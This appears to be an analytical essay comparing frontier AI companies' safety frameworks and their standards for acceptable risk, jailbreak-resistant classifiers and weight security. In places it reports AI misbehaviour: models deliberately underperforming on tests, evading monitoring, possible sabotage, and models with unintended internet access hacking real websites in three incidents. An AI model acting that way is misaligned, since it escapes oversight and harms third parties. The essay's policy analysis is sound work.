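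Suppose Google's experts estimated that releasing a model would raise the yearly chance of a severe biological attack by one in 10,000. One reviewer might consider that tiny, while another might point out that a company releasing ten such models would add roughly one in 1,000 each year. Even if both accepted the estimate, nothing in the framework would settle their disagreement.

A reader could infer a stricter standard from the text. Google's glossary describes acceptable levels of residual risk as "determined by the T/CCLs as relevant", where T/CCLs are the Tracked and Critical levels. A model below every level is acceptable by definition. So a more capable model might count as acceptable if its safeguards left attackers with no more help than they could get from a model just below the relevant level. Red-teamers could roughly test this by comparing what they extract from the protected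 model with the abilities that define the level. But Google doesn't state this standard, and some of the factors it weighs could justify accepting more risk than the standard would allow.

For misuse, those factors are:

- how well the safeguards work, judged for example by refusal rates and resistance to jailbreaks
- how likely misuse is and how bad it would be, including the chance that someone gets around the safeguards or that the model's capabilities improve after the assessment
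- how widely Google will deploy the model
- what other public models can do and how well protected they are
- how often people have attempted such misuse, and how severe the results were

When Google judges deployment safeguards for the research and stealth levels, it considers the model's own tendencies and leaves out the comparison with other public models.

The list of factors does constrain the discussion. Google indicates how several of them affect the protection needed. A small private release needs less than a public one, and frequent attempts at misuse call for stronger safeguards. An outsider could also notice if an assessment ignored a factor. But Google says only that an assessment "could" take the factors into account, and it doesn't give them weights, so a reader can't tell whether a very effective filter or a very small release would be enough on its own.

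When a model reaches a Critical level, the assessment also needs a safety case, which Google defines as "an assessable argument" that severe risks have fallen to an acceptable level. This is a real requirement, because someone has to set out the reasoning and someone else has to review it before deployment. However, Google doesn't define the acceptable level, and a safety case can't define it either, because it only argues that risks have fallen to that level.

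### "Or we otherwise assess"

Security looks more definite because the levels have numbers. Google takes them from RAND, a research organization that graded protections for model weights by the kind of attacker they should withstand. Google added level 2+, which builds on RAND's level 2 with defenses against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. These might include dedicated insider-risk teams and red-teaming that simulates well-resourced adversaries. Level 3 may add measures to stop any one person from accessing the weights alone, and level 4 may isolate the weights further and harden the data centers.

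Google is unusually frank about the risk its cyber recommendation would leave in place. It acknowledges that well-resourced state attackers might want such a model, but still recommends only level 2+ because defenders could automate their work, society could adapt after a theft, and stronger security would, in its view, hold back innovation too much. Each of these claims is specific enough for a critic to dispute. The passages on deployment safeguards contain nothing as specific.

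Google will accept a model's security if it reaches the recommended level "or we otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate", so a model can pass without reaching that level. Google might judge the security adequate, for example, because the protections match or exceed those on comparable models, or because the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. These are only examples, so Google could also rely on a reason it hasn't listed.

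Under the second half of the rule, if a model reached the Critical cyber level while its weights had only level 2 protection, Google could find that protection adequate and continue both development and internal use, even though the recommended level is 2+. It could do the same with a model that automates AI research and has less than level 4 protection. The two Tracked levels have no recommended security level, so a finding of adequacy is the only route available for them.

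The ground about publishing weights is particularly awkward because Google itself warns that releasing weights may allow people to remove its built-in safeguards. An openly released model would still have to satisfy the separate rule on deployment safeguards, but refusals would offer little protection and Google couldn't monitor copies running on other people's computers.

Some flexibility is reasonable because security engineers can often meet the same goal in different ways. Google also says that its protections may commonly exceed the recommended baselines, and it aligns itself with RAND's goals rather than RAND's lists of concrete measures, which RAND never intended as a compliance standard. But this flexibility also means that outsiders can't infer a model's security from its capability level. Google could reduce that problem, without revealing anything useful to a thief, by disclosing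 whenever it relies on the exception and on which ground.

### Immature science and proportionate judgment

Google defends its reliance on judgment by noting that the science of assessing AI risk is still developing, so assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". It therefore treats proportionality as central, meaning that safeguards should match the expected impact of a model's risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". Google also says it can't always anticipate which safeguards will suit models beyond today's frontier, and may choose them only when a model reaches the relevant capability level.

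The immaturity of the science is a good reason not to fix every safeguard in advance, since a filter that works against today's jailbreaks may be useless in a year. It is a weaker reason for not stating an acceptable level of risk. Setting that level is mostly a decision about how much danger to impose on other people, and Google would still have to make it with better measurements. Uncertainty could even be a reason to require a wide margin below whatever limit Google chose.

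Proportionality doesn't define acceptable risk either. It implies that a model capable of helping to kill thousands needs stronger safeguards than one capable of helping to kill ten, but it doesn't establish how strong the safeguards must be in either case. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), Google's announcement of the previous version, described safety cases as showing that risks had been reduced to "manageable levels", a standard no easier to test than "acceptable".

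### What changed from version 3.0

Version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published on 22 September 2025, called its rules "Risk Acceptance Criteria" but introduced the conditions for misuse and research levels with "if, for example". Google could therefore have accepted a model on other grounds. Version 3.1 drops "for example" and raises the recommended security for the misuse levels from 2 to 2+.

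Version 3.1 also gives a better example of evidence that might count in favor of safeguards. Google had previously suggested test results implying that the risk was substantially lower than it would be without the safeguards, but a large reduction can still leave a large risk. The new example is evidence that attackers are unlikely to get around the safeguards at all.

For misalignment, Version 3.0 had two "illustrative" Critical levels for models that might undermine human control, but no rule for accepting the risk at either. Version 3.1 adds a rule but reclassifies the lower level as Tracked, with almost the same definition, so a model that reaches it doesn't need a safety case. Version 3.1 also drops the higher level, which was for models that could undermine control even while people monitored their written reasoning. Google had listed safeguards for that level as future work.

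Google also made it easier to skip a fresh assessment. Under version 3.0 of its framework, a new version of a model needed one if its capabilities had materially increased. Now it needs one only if Google also believes that the increase could materially undermine Google's reasons for accepting the risk.

### How Google applied the rule in 2026

The undefined phrase hardly matters while models stay below every level. In its model card of 26 August 2026 for Gemini 3.5 Audio, a group of speech translation and transcription models, Google DeepMind (2026) relied on tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash, its most generally capable models at the time. It found that these two models "did not reach any Tracked or Critical Capability Levels". Under the framework, that is enough to make the risk acceptable.

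An earlier version of the card, Google's *Gemini 3.5 Audio Model Card*, gives more of the reasoning. Google saw no need for a separate full assessment because the translation model was less capable than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had not reached a Critical level. This inference is reasonable for biology or hacking. It is weaker for manipulation, because a model that speaks to people in real time might influence them in ways that a test of a generally smarter model would miss.

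Gemini 3.1 Pro was also closer to a threshold than the August finding suggests. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an analysis of Google's February model card, notes that the model had reached the alert threshold for cyber, as Gemini 3 Pro had before it. Google wrote that it continued "to deploy mitigations in this domain". Cyber has no Tracked level, so the acceptance rule treats a model between the alert threshold and the Critical level the same as a harmless one. Google has to plan a response, but the rule doesn't require it to assess the risk that remains after safeguards.

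Google published more evidence for Gemini 4 Argon, a stronger model that it introduced at the end of September. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, has more than 90 pages and covers external tests in all three misuse areas. For biological and chemical risks, it also considers whether the model recognized tests or deliberately did badly on them. Google evaluated the coverage of its misuse safeguards and their resistance to jailbreaks, which bears on the first factor in its list. But the framework has no method for converting a jailbreak result into an added likelihood of harm, so Google still has to use judgment when it applies the rule to such results.

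In the report, Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and that some components of the work "are getting automated, but humans remain involved". The first finding concerns the acceleration level, which requires progress to be "substantially accelerating". Google does not define "significant" or "substantially" with a number, so another assessor could look at the same speed-up and disagree.

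The finding about human involvement is only indirect evidence about the automation level. It describes how Google's teams work now, while the level depends on whether a model *can* do all of a team's work. It is still some evidence, because Google has a strong incentive to automate its research as far as it can. But habit and caution could keep people involved for a while after a model became able to replace them.

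Argon's first release also shows how the scope of a deployment can affect the judgment. Google initially withheld the model from the public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that it went to selected cyber defenders through the Fairwind Program. Without guardrails, that release relied heavily on vetting, as OpenAI's restricted version of Astra did. On 10 November, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced another model in the family, this time for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. By Google's own reasoning, a release that broad needs stronger safeguards than one to a vetted group, but the framework doesn't specify how much stronger.

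## Why did Anthropic replace required safeguards with a "strong argument"?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) made a promise much like OpenAI's and Google's. It publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards would "keep risks below acceptable levels". Anthropic dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July and was still the newest on Anthropic's policy page on 2 December. It recommends that frontier developers "make a strong argument" that their models won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic expects to meet some of the policy's recommendations itself but, with narrow exceptions, doesn't promise to stop if it can't.

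### From lists of controls to outcomes

The first version, published in September 2023, sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with a list of required controls. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and the stricter ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. It later explained that safeguards were harder to specify for models still several generations away.

The testing rules were specific too. Anthropic had to test its models every three months and keep a sixfold buffer between current models and the next threshold. Such exact rules are easy to check, but they are also easy to break. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, run others without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities and, in one domain, hadn't designed its tests to establish the buffer. The buffer problem matters much more than the delay, because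 Anthropic had committed to a margin that it couldn't estimate with confidence.

Version 2.0, published the same month, gave Anthropic two ways to justify going ahead. It could make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from the capability thresholds, or it could put the required safeguards in place. It also replaced the ASL-3 list of controls with two standards that described outcomes:

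- The *deployment standard* required safeguards robust to persistent attempts to misuse the dangerous capability. A system open to the public had to pass intensive red-teaming. For internal use and sufficiently trusted users, Anthropic could rely on access controls and monitoring instead.
- The *security standard* required the model's weights to be highly protected against theft by most attackers.

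Anthropic published plans for meeting both standards, such as layered filters, approval by several people for access to the weights, and fake weights to expose intruders. But the plans were non-binding, and someone still had to judge whether the result was "robust" and which attackers fell outside "most". In version 2.2, dated 14 May 2025, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders. Previously it had excluded only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. It reasoned that few employees could steal the weights, and that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to give many people access to an unguarded model. So Anthropic was relying on argument to decide what was enough well before 2026.

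### How Claude Opus 4 passed

Anthropic first deployed a model under ASL-3 that same month, when it released Claude Opus 4. It never established that the model had crossed the threshold for help with biological weapons. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) describes a trial in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring such a weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%. That is about 2.5 times as much, below the 2.8 times Anthropic had set as the mark for ASL-3. Every participant made critical errors. However, biosecurity experts from the consultancy Deloitte found that the model substantially increased the risk at some stages of the process, and Anthropic was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for ASL-3.

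Anthropic took a cautious approach to the trigger and applied the stronger safeguards to a model that had not reached the threshold on its most realistic test. Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 42%, stayed at ASL-2.

Anthropic's case that its safeguards were sufficient rested mainly on classifiers, separate AI systems that read prompts and answers in real time and block dangerous ones. Anthropic was most worried about universal jailbreaks, single techniques that get past the safeguards on almost any question in a field. In its May 2025 Safeguards Report, it predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would "generally be available for 1 day out of 5–10, or less". If they were far more common, Anthropic expected to notice and to consider burdensome remedies.

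That is a forecast, not a requirement, but it is more exact than anything in OpenAI's or Google's frameworks about how often safeguards may fail. It is also less reassuring than it sounds, since one day in five is 73 days a year. Anthropic tolerates that many because, like OpenAI, it expects a biological attacker to need sustained help, probably dozens of answers over weeks or longer. Jailbreaks also tend to make a model's answers worse. But a patient attacker could save questions for the days when a jailbreak worked, and Anthropic acknowledges that it isn't confident either way about whether one long session could yield a usable plan.

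### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), dated 24 February, separated what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It lists both in one table, which version 3.4 keeps with some changes to the thresholds.

| Capability threshold in version 3.4 | What Anthropic plans to do | What a developer should argue strongly |
|---|---|---|
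| Significantly helps people with basic technical training make or obtain known types of chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | Individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replaces the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons | Extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and advise policymakers | The same for well-resourced groups, probably with security near RAND's level 4 |
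| Could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier | Describe the models' behavior, the monitoring and the risk in its Risk Reports | The models won't carry out such sabotage |
| Automates or dramatically speeds up research, including AI research | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development, study the models' alignment and improve its red-teaming | Neither state-backed users nor the company's own CEO could use the models for catastrophe, and the models are unlikely to cause one themselves |

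The gap between the recommendation and what Anthropic expects to do widens as the danger grows. For known weapons, Anthropic expects to meet the recommendation continuously, though it won't guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting. For automated research, it expects only to lead the industry in reducing risk and says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level".

Anthropic doesn't define a strong argument. It concedes that developers may have very different views of good risk assessment. It would prefer third parties, ideally under regulation, to decide which arguments are adequate, but until they do, it judges its own arguments.

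Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The delay can also end when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so a pause could end because a rival had caught up, even if the model was no safer. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and it will match or exceed their overall protection.

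### The company's reasons

The capability thresholds turned out to be much blurrier than Anthropic expected. Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that their risks were low, but the tests didn't show that the risks were high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models exist by the time such studies finish. Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and rival companies to act, but the case for acting was weak when it was unclear whether a model had reached one.

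This explains why the thresholds failed as a public warning, but not why Anthropic had to drop the promise. With Opus 4, the company had already dealt with uncertainty in a workable way, by adding the safeguards whenever it couldn't rule out the danger.

Anthropic also argues, in an appendix to the new policy, that a list of controls for future models would be "overly rigid". Google makes a similar argument. But Anthropic had largely solved this problem in 2024, when it began to specify outcomes for ASL-3. It could have bound itself to an outcome for later levels too.

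Anthropic's most important argument is that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Some later safeguards might also be impossible for any company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites RAND's judgment that its highest security level, meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states, is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. Governments had also moved slowly and had come to put competitiveness first. Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that it could easily comply, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

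Still, Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses and reckless ones overtake it, had "not yet arisen". It also wrote that it had met ASL-3 alone and at reasonable cost. The argument therefore supports releasing the company from promises it can't keep, but not making the standard for known biological weapons optional.

### What would count as failing?

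For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic can fall short in two ways, and one is much easier to detect than the other.

Anthropic's own plan is the more definite of the two. It says Anthropic will keep classifiers "at least as robust" as the first ones it deployed, along with access controls, red-teaming, bug bounties (payments to outsiders who find flaws) and security for the model weights. An outside laboratory could attack the old and new classifiers with the same effort and compare the results. If the new ones failed more often, Anthropic would have broken its plan. The plan does let Anthropic change individual measures. By February 2026, for instance, it had "de-emphasized" the slower monitoring of past conversations that it described in May 2025, because the results weren't useful enough to act on. That change would have breached a strict list of controls, but it breaches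 this plan only if it weakened the overall protection.

It is harder to tell when a company has failed the recommended standard, because "significantly more likely" has no number or baseline date. Anthropic doesn't list results that would defeat its argument, but readers can infer some from the assumptions it states in the February Risk Report.

| Assumption | Evidence in February 2026 | A result that should defeat it |
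|---|---|---|
| Highly effective public jailbreaks are rare | Anthropic knew of none in more than six months | Such jailbreaks are available much more often than one day in five |
| An amateur needs help for weeks or months | Anthropic's expectation, which it holds with some uncertainty | A trial in which one session is enough |
| Vetted users won't misuse unfiltered access | Manual vetting and searches for leaked credentials | A terrorist gets sustained help through a vetted account |
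| Most attackers can't steal the weights | Stronger security than for ASL-2 models | An ordinary criminal group steals them |
| The classifiers run wherever they are needed | Regular identical tests on Anthropic's own platform and two cloud services | A large group of users turns out to have no classifiers |

The evidence that the safeguards work is mixed. Anthropic paid up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and more than 100 hackers a month took part in the program, so the lack of public jailbreaks is some evidence that the safeguards hold. But Anthropic took longer than it had hoped to fix the jailbreaks that testers found privately. Access without classifiers was also fairly widespread. A single life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions, and the government version had no cap on users with US security clearances. Anthropic called misuse through these exemptions "unlikely,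 though not implausible". It withheld one of its eight variants of the threat from the public report.

On this evidence, Anthropic found that its ASL-3 models might meet the capability threshold and that its safeguards met the recommended standard. It rated the remaining risk "very low but not negligible".

The last assumption in the table was already false. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the classifiers had not covered conversations with contractors from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed ASL-3 models, until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap in August. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the document, Anthropic had not noticed it earlier and retroactively raised its rating of the risk, though not above "low".

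A written argument can be well reasoned and still rest on a claim about the company's own systems that nobody has checked. Anthropic had described the classifiers as a central protection for these models without knowing that a large group of people was using the models without them. The February verdict may still be defensible on a strict reading, since the recommended argument covers only "product surfaces" and stolen weights, and a contractor's tool may be neither.

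Under version 3.4, failure does not trigger an automatic pause at this threshold. Anthropic has to report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it described, usually in the next Risk Report, and its CEO and the officer responsible for the policy decide how to respond.

### How the Risk Reports reach a verdict

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. For each threat, it estimates the residual risk. It also considers whether its models have crossed the threshold and, where relevant, whether its safeguards meet the recommendation. It then explains whether the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic had tried the format on misalignment in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible.

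The first full report, in February 2026, concentrated on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model.

| Threat | Main basis for the verdict | Rating of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by a model | No sign of dangerous long-term goals, limited ability to deceive, internal monitoring | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research | The model can't do the work | Very low |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Safeguards | Very low but not negligible |
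| Novel chemical and biological weapons | The model can't give enough help | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic relied mainly on safeguards in only one of the four cases. For automated research and novel weapons, it relied on limits to the model's abilities, and its conclusions there show how it handles mixed test results.

On novel weapons, Opus 4.6 scored 0.60 on questions about engineering harmless biological agents, while people with PhDs scored 0.14. It also passed the upper threshold on three of six computational biology tasks. But in another trial, PhD-level experts tried to work out how to reconstruct a difficult virus, and the protocols contained an average of 5.6 critical failures. Anthropic had decided that an average of 1.8 or more would count towards ruling out the danger, so this result was well on the safe side of a clear threshold. However, Anthropic had no published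 rule for weighing it against the more worrying scores.

In the same chapter, Anthropic questioned whether it should reduce this risk as far as possible. Blocking every relevant use could hold back valuable medical research, and the company wasn't sure that any way of making the risk very low would pass a cost-benefit test for society. This is an unusually direct admission that reducing a risk "enough" may mean accepting more risk in exchange for more benefit.

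The verdict on automated research relied more on opinion. Anthropic would have ruled out equivalence to an entry-level researcher if Opus 4.6 had scored below 0.6 on a set of research tasks, but it scored 0.613. Anthropic then surveyed 16 of its technical staff. None thought the model could replace such a researcher within three months, even with better tools, and they cited its trouble with vague, week-long tasks. Matching an entry-level researcher is much easier than automating a whole team's work, so the score alone didn't put Opus 4.6 over the threshold. But METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

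By November, both the answer and the definition had changed. Under version 3.0, a model crossed the research threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Under version 3.4, the threshold is crossed if Anthropic observes *or expects* a doubling in the pace of progress, AI-driven research plausibly explains the doubling, and progress seems likely to accelerate further. Models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost would also count. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

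Five days later, in a filing for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that in the safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic had found that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two findings are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the company's research as a whole. But Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend on having, or being about to have, a "highly capable" model, and a finding about the company's overall progress leaves it unclear which model, if any, qualifies.

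Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes a more elaborate argument about misalignment, in eight numbered claims. The first is that the models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", and later ones cover the harm to expect from known and unknown kinds of misalignment. Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". This structure makes the argument easier to attack, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz did so at length in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He accepted several of the claims but doubted that Anthropic would notice a model misbehaving. He noted that Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet in 141,006 test runs, and that in three incidents they hacked real websites. The company found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

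The final step, weighing risks against benefits, has so far mattered little. In February Anthropic found that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because the risks were low and its position at the frontier let it do useful things, such as supporting medical research, developing safety techniques that other companies could copy, and advising governments. It also warned that its progress might speed up less careful developers, an effect it said was hard to analyze. Almost all of these benefits come from Anthropic being a leading AI company, so they would count in favor of nearly any model it wanted to release. Anthropic doesn't indicate how large a risk the benefits could justify, though it expects them to matter more to its argument if the risks rise.

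### The lost promise and the case for candor

The obvious objection to version 3.0 is that Anthropic gave up its promise just as keeping it was about to become burdensome. Mowshowitz argues more broadly that companies now treat their thresholds as approximate. If a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, he expects the company to rewrite the threshold or find some other way around it. He wants companies to honor a threshold even when they think a particular case shouldn't count, because "that is what commitments are for". He accepts that rules can sometimes be loosened, but thinks the bar for doing so should be much higher, especially when a decision is pending.

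The record partly supports Mowshowitz. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic reported that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had reached the threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Two weeks later, it removed that threshold in version 3.0. Mowshowitz also worries that the threshold for novel weapons, as revised in May, now covers only models that substitute for scarce experts, but the same revision lowered the scale of harm involved, from far beyond COVID-19 to comparable with it. Anthropic revised the research threshold in July, but still declared in November that it had met the revised threshold.

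The value of the old promise is debatable, because Anthropic had never defined "acceptable levels" or most of ASL-4 and could rewrite the policy whenever its board agreed. But Anthropic itself says that the need to comply with ASL-3 pushed it to develop increasingly accurate classifiers. This may be the best evidence against the change, because it suggests that a requirement worked even though its standard was vague.

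Anthropic hopes that public goals can create similar pressure. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists targets that the company will grade itself on, though they aren't "hard commitments". One was to build a method of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers that matched what its bug bounty participants could find together. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company completed this in October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. The goal had a date and a benchmark, so it is easier to check than the "strong argument" it is meant to support, but the only consequence of missing it would have been some embarrassment for Anthropic.

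The best argument for the new approach is how much outsiders have learned from it. Under a pass-or-fail rule, they learn only that the company believes it complied. The 186-page August report disclosed the missing classifiers, a higher rating for misalignment and an unreleased model somewhat more capable than any that Anthropic had released. Mowshowitz had doubted that the reports would be useful, but wrote that he had been wrong because they contained alarming information that Anthropic didn't have to share. The old policy was also in force for most of the eleven months without classifiers, and its stricter promise didn't prevent or reveal the gap.

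That is a good reason to publish Risk Reports, but not to give up the promise, because a company can publish the reports and keep the promise. The reports also come out on their own schedule, not with each release, and describe the company's models as they stood up to 30 days earlier. A reader who finds a report's argument weak is therefore usually objecting to a model that people are already using.

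Anthropic can still hold back whenever it chooses, and it did so in November, when it put off training its next model for at least six weeks. That month, its chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Like the promises the policy began with, this one is conditional, but the condition is now what the company believes.

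## Do other companies set a clearer bar?

xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, probably came closest. In August 2025 it published two test scores that a model had to achieve before release, but it dropped both in June 2026. Meta and Microsoft give no numbers, though they do describe how harmless a dangerous model must become once its safeguards are on. Amazon asks only for "appropriate" safeguards.

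The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) separates "enabling capability thresholds", which act as triggers, from "acceptable training or deployment thresholds", where a standard for adequate risk reduction belongs. Meta and Microsoft use one scale for both purposes. If a model tests as too dangerous, they have to bring its risk down to a lower level on that scale before release.

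### Bringing a model down a level

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, version 2 (2026), sorts models into three levels by what they could do without safeguards. A model is High if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to one of Meta's threat scenarios, such as a small group with little skill completing the laboratory work for a known biological weapon. It is "moderate or lower" if it couldn't substantially contribute to any of them. Meta will deploy a High model only after validating that the safeguards in place "reduce risk to that of a moderate or lower model".

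Meta states this standard outright, while a reader could only infer one like it from Google's glossary. Testers can also check whether a model meets Meta's standard by attacking the protected model and judging whether anything they extract would substantially help with a scenario. Some of the scenarios are fairly concrete, such as the automated discovery and exploitation of flaws in popular software that would take human experts a month or more, on average, to find.

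The trouble is the word "substantially", since Meta's threshold table doesn't attach an amount to it.

Meta is also less consistent about Critical models, its top level. In the table, it allows further development if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", which is as vague as Google's phrase. In the text that follows, it requires safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower, which could be a much stricter standard. Meta also qualifies its security promise more for Critical models than for High ones, even though they are more dangerous. For a High model, it promises access controls and other protections against theft. For a Critical model, it promises heightened access controls only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable".

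Meta takes a more original approach to loss of control, treating the failure of particular controls as the outcome to prevent instead of listing the disasters an uncontrolled AI system might cause. One such failure is losing the ability to evaluate a model before deployment, for instance because its behavior in tests "consistently fails to predict" its behavior afterwards. Another is losing the ability to monitor the model. Testers can look for both before anyone gets hurt. OpenAI has admitted that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra covertly underperforming. Under Meta's approach, that would bear directly on the model's risk level.

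Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026) rates models low, medium, high or critical. Safeguards must bring a model rated high or critical down to low or medium. The levels are clearest for autonomy. A model rated low can do a few basic tasks that would take a person less than an hour, and one rated medium can do a few hours' work but needs help with complicated errors. A model rated high can complete several days of general work, or the vast majority of coding tasks at an expert's level. One rated critical can fully automate AI research for a fraction of what human researchers cost.

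Those levels are good capability thresholds, but they are a strange test of whether a risk has been adequately resolved. A filter can stop a model from answering questions about pathogens, but it can't reduce several days of competent software work to a few hours' worth without spoiling the product, so it is hard to see how a model rated high for autonomy could ever return to medium. Microsoft could restrict the model's access or supervise it closely, but the levels describe what a model is able to do, which neither measure changes.

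Microsoft also checks its safeguards by evaluating the model again once they are in place. OpenAI dropped this method because refusals can hide what a model is able to do. Microsoft's definitions allow the same problem, because a model counts as low for weapons if it "does not respond" to the relevant queries, regardless of what it knows. Microsoft includes adversarial testing in its capability evaluations, and the second round would be much stronger evidence if testers tried equally hard to break the safeguards.

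To release a model that reaches low or medium risk, Microsoft's executives also need a written case that its marginal benefits "outweigh any residual risk" and that it can be deployed securely. Microsoft provides no method for comparing benefits with risks. For loss of control and harmful manipulation, it has no risk levels yet and acknowledges that it is still researching "appropriate risk acceptance criteria".

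### "Appropriate" safeguards, and no framework at all

In its *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, one of the twelve policies that METR counted in December 2025, Amazon promises not to deploy models that exceed its risk thresholds "without appropriate safeguards in place". The thresholds cover weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Amazon also uses the word "appropriate" in its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* statement, an account of its practices for the OECD, an intergovernmental body. The word doesn't specify which safeguards would be enough.

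Amazon's framework is much more specific about security. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' frameworks, gave it the highest mark for security measures because it describes them over nearly three pages and names particular encryption standards, which an auditor could check. These measures protect the model's weights from theft, but they don't stop a customer from getting the released model's help with an attack.

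NVIDIA's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* defines risk as "likelihood x severity x observability", according to SaferAI. A company could use such a formula to set a threshold for acceptable risk, but SaferAI's raters found no apparent connection between NVIDIA's scores and particular scenarios of harm. Without that connection, a lower score doesn't show that any route to a catastrophe has become less likely.

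Several large developers had published no framework by 3 June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its index: Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China, and Mistral in France. Z.ai and Mistral had promised one at Seoul. The institute attributed the three Chinese companies' ratings largely to China's regulations rather than to the companies' own leadership on safety. It called leaving the matter entirely to government guidance "complete passivity".

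### xAI's two numbers

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated 20 August, set two "risk acceptance criteria" for deployment, and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) repeated them on 30 December. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry. It also had to have a dishonesty rate of less than 1 in 2 on a test called MASK.

xAI built the set of biology and chemistry questions with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and included harmless queries as well as restricted ones. It had worked with outside experts to identify the steps at which an attacker was most likely to get stuck, such as obtaining controlled supplies, producing a listed pathogen or growing a virus in animal cells. Filters watched conversations for these topics and returned a brief refusal. So the 1-in-20 limit had a sensible threat model behind it, and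 it measured something close to what a safeguard is supposed to do.

However, xAI left out much of what an outsider would need to repeat the test. The December framework doesn't specify the number of questions, whether testers disguised them with jailbreaks, or whether a useless answer counted the same as a useful one. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) does give such details for a separate set of thousands of queries about serious crimes. A second model graded the responses, and xAI tried the queries without a jailbreak, with one in the user's message, and with one in the system's instructions.

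MASK is a public honesty test that compares what a model states when asked neutrally with what it states under pressure to lie. xAI used it as its criterion for loss of control, and a model that lied 49% of the time would pass. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on the AI Lab Watch blog, argued that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". That seems right, and passing would have been weak evidence even if the threshold were 1 in 100. A model that lies about a product when told to act as a salesman might never sabotage anything, and a model that answers honestly in conversation might still cause serious damage when it controls a computer.

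xAI didn't apply the rule strictly either. When it released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model, it wrote that the MASK results didn't currently pose serious concerns because it didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. The model had apparently missed the mark. As *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* pointed out, the rule made no exception for coding models. The critique added that xAI hadn't reported whether it met the 1-in-20 limit, and called both thresholds "near-meaningless".

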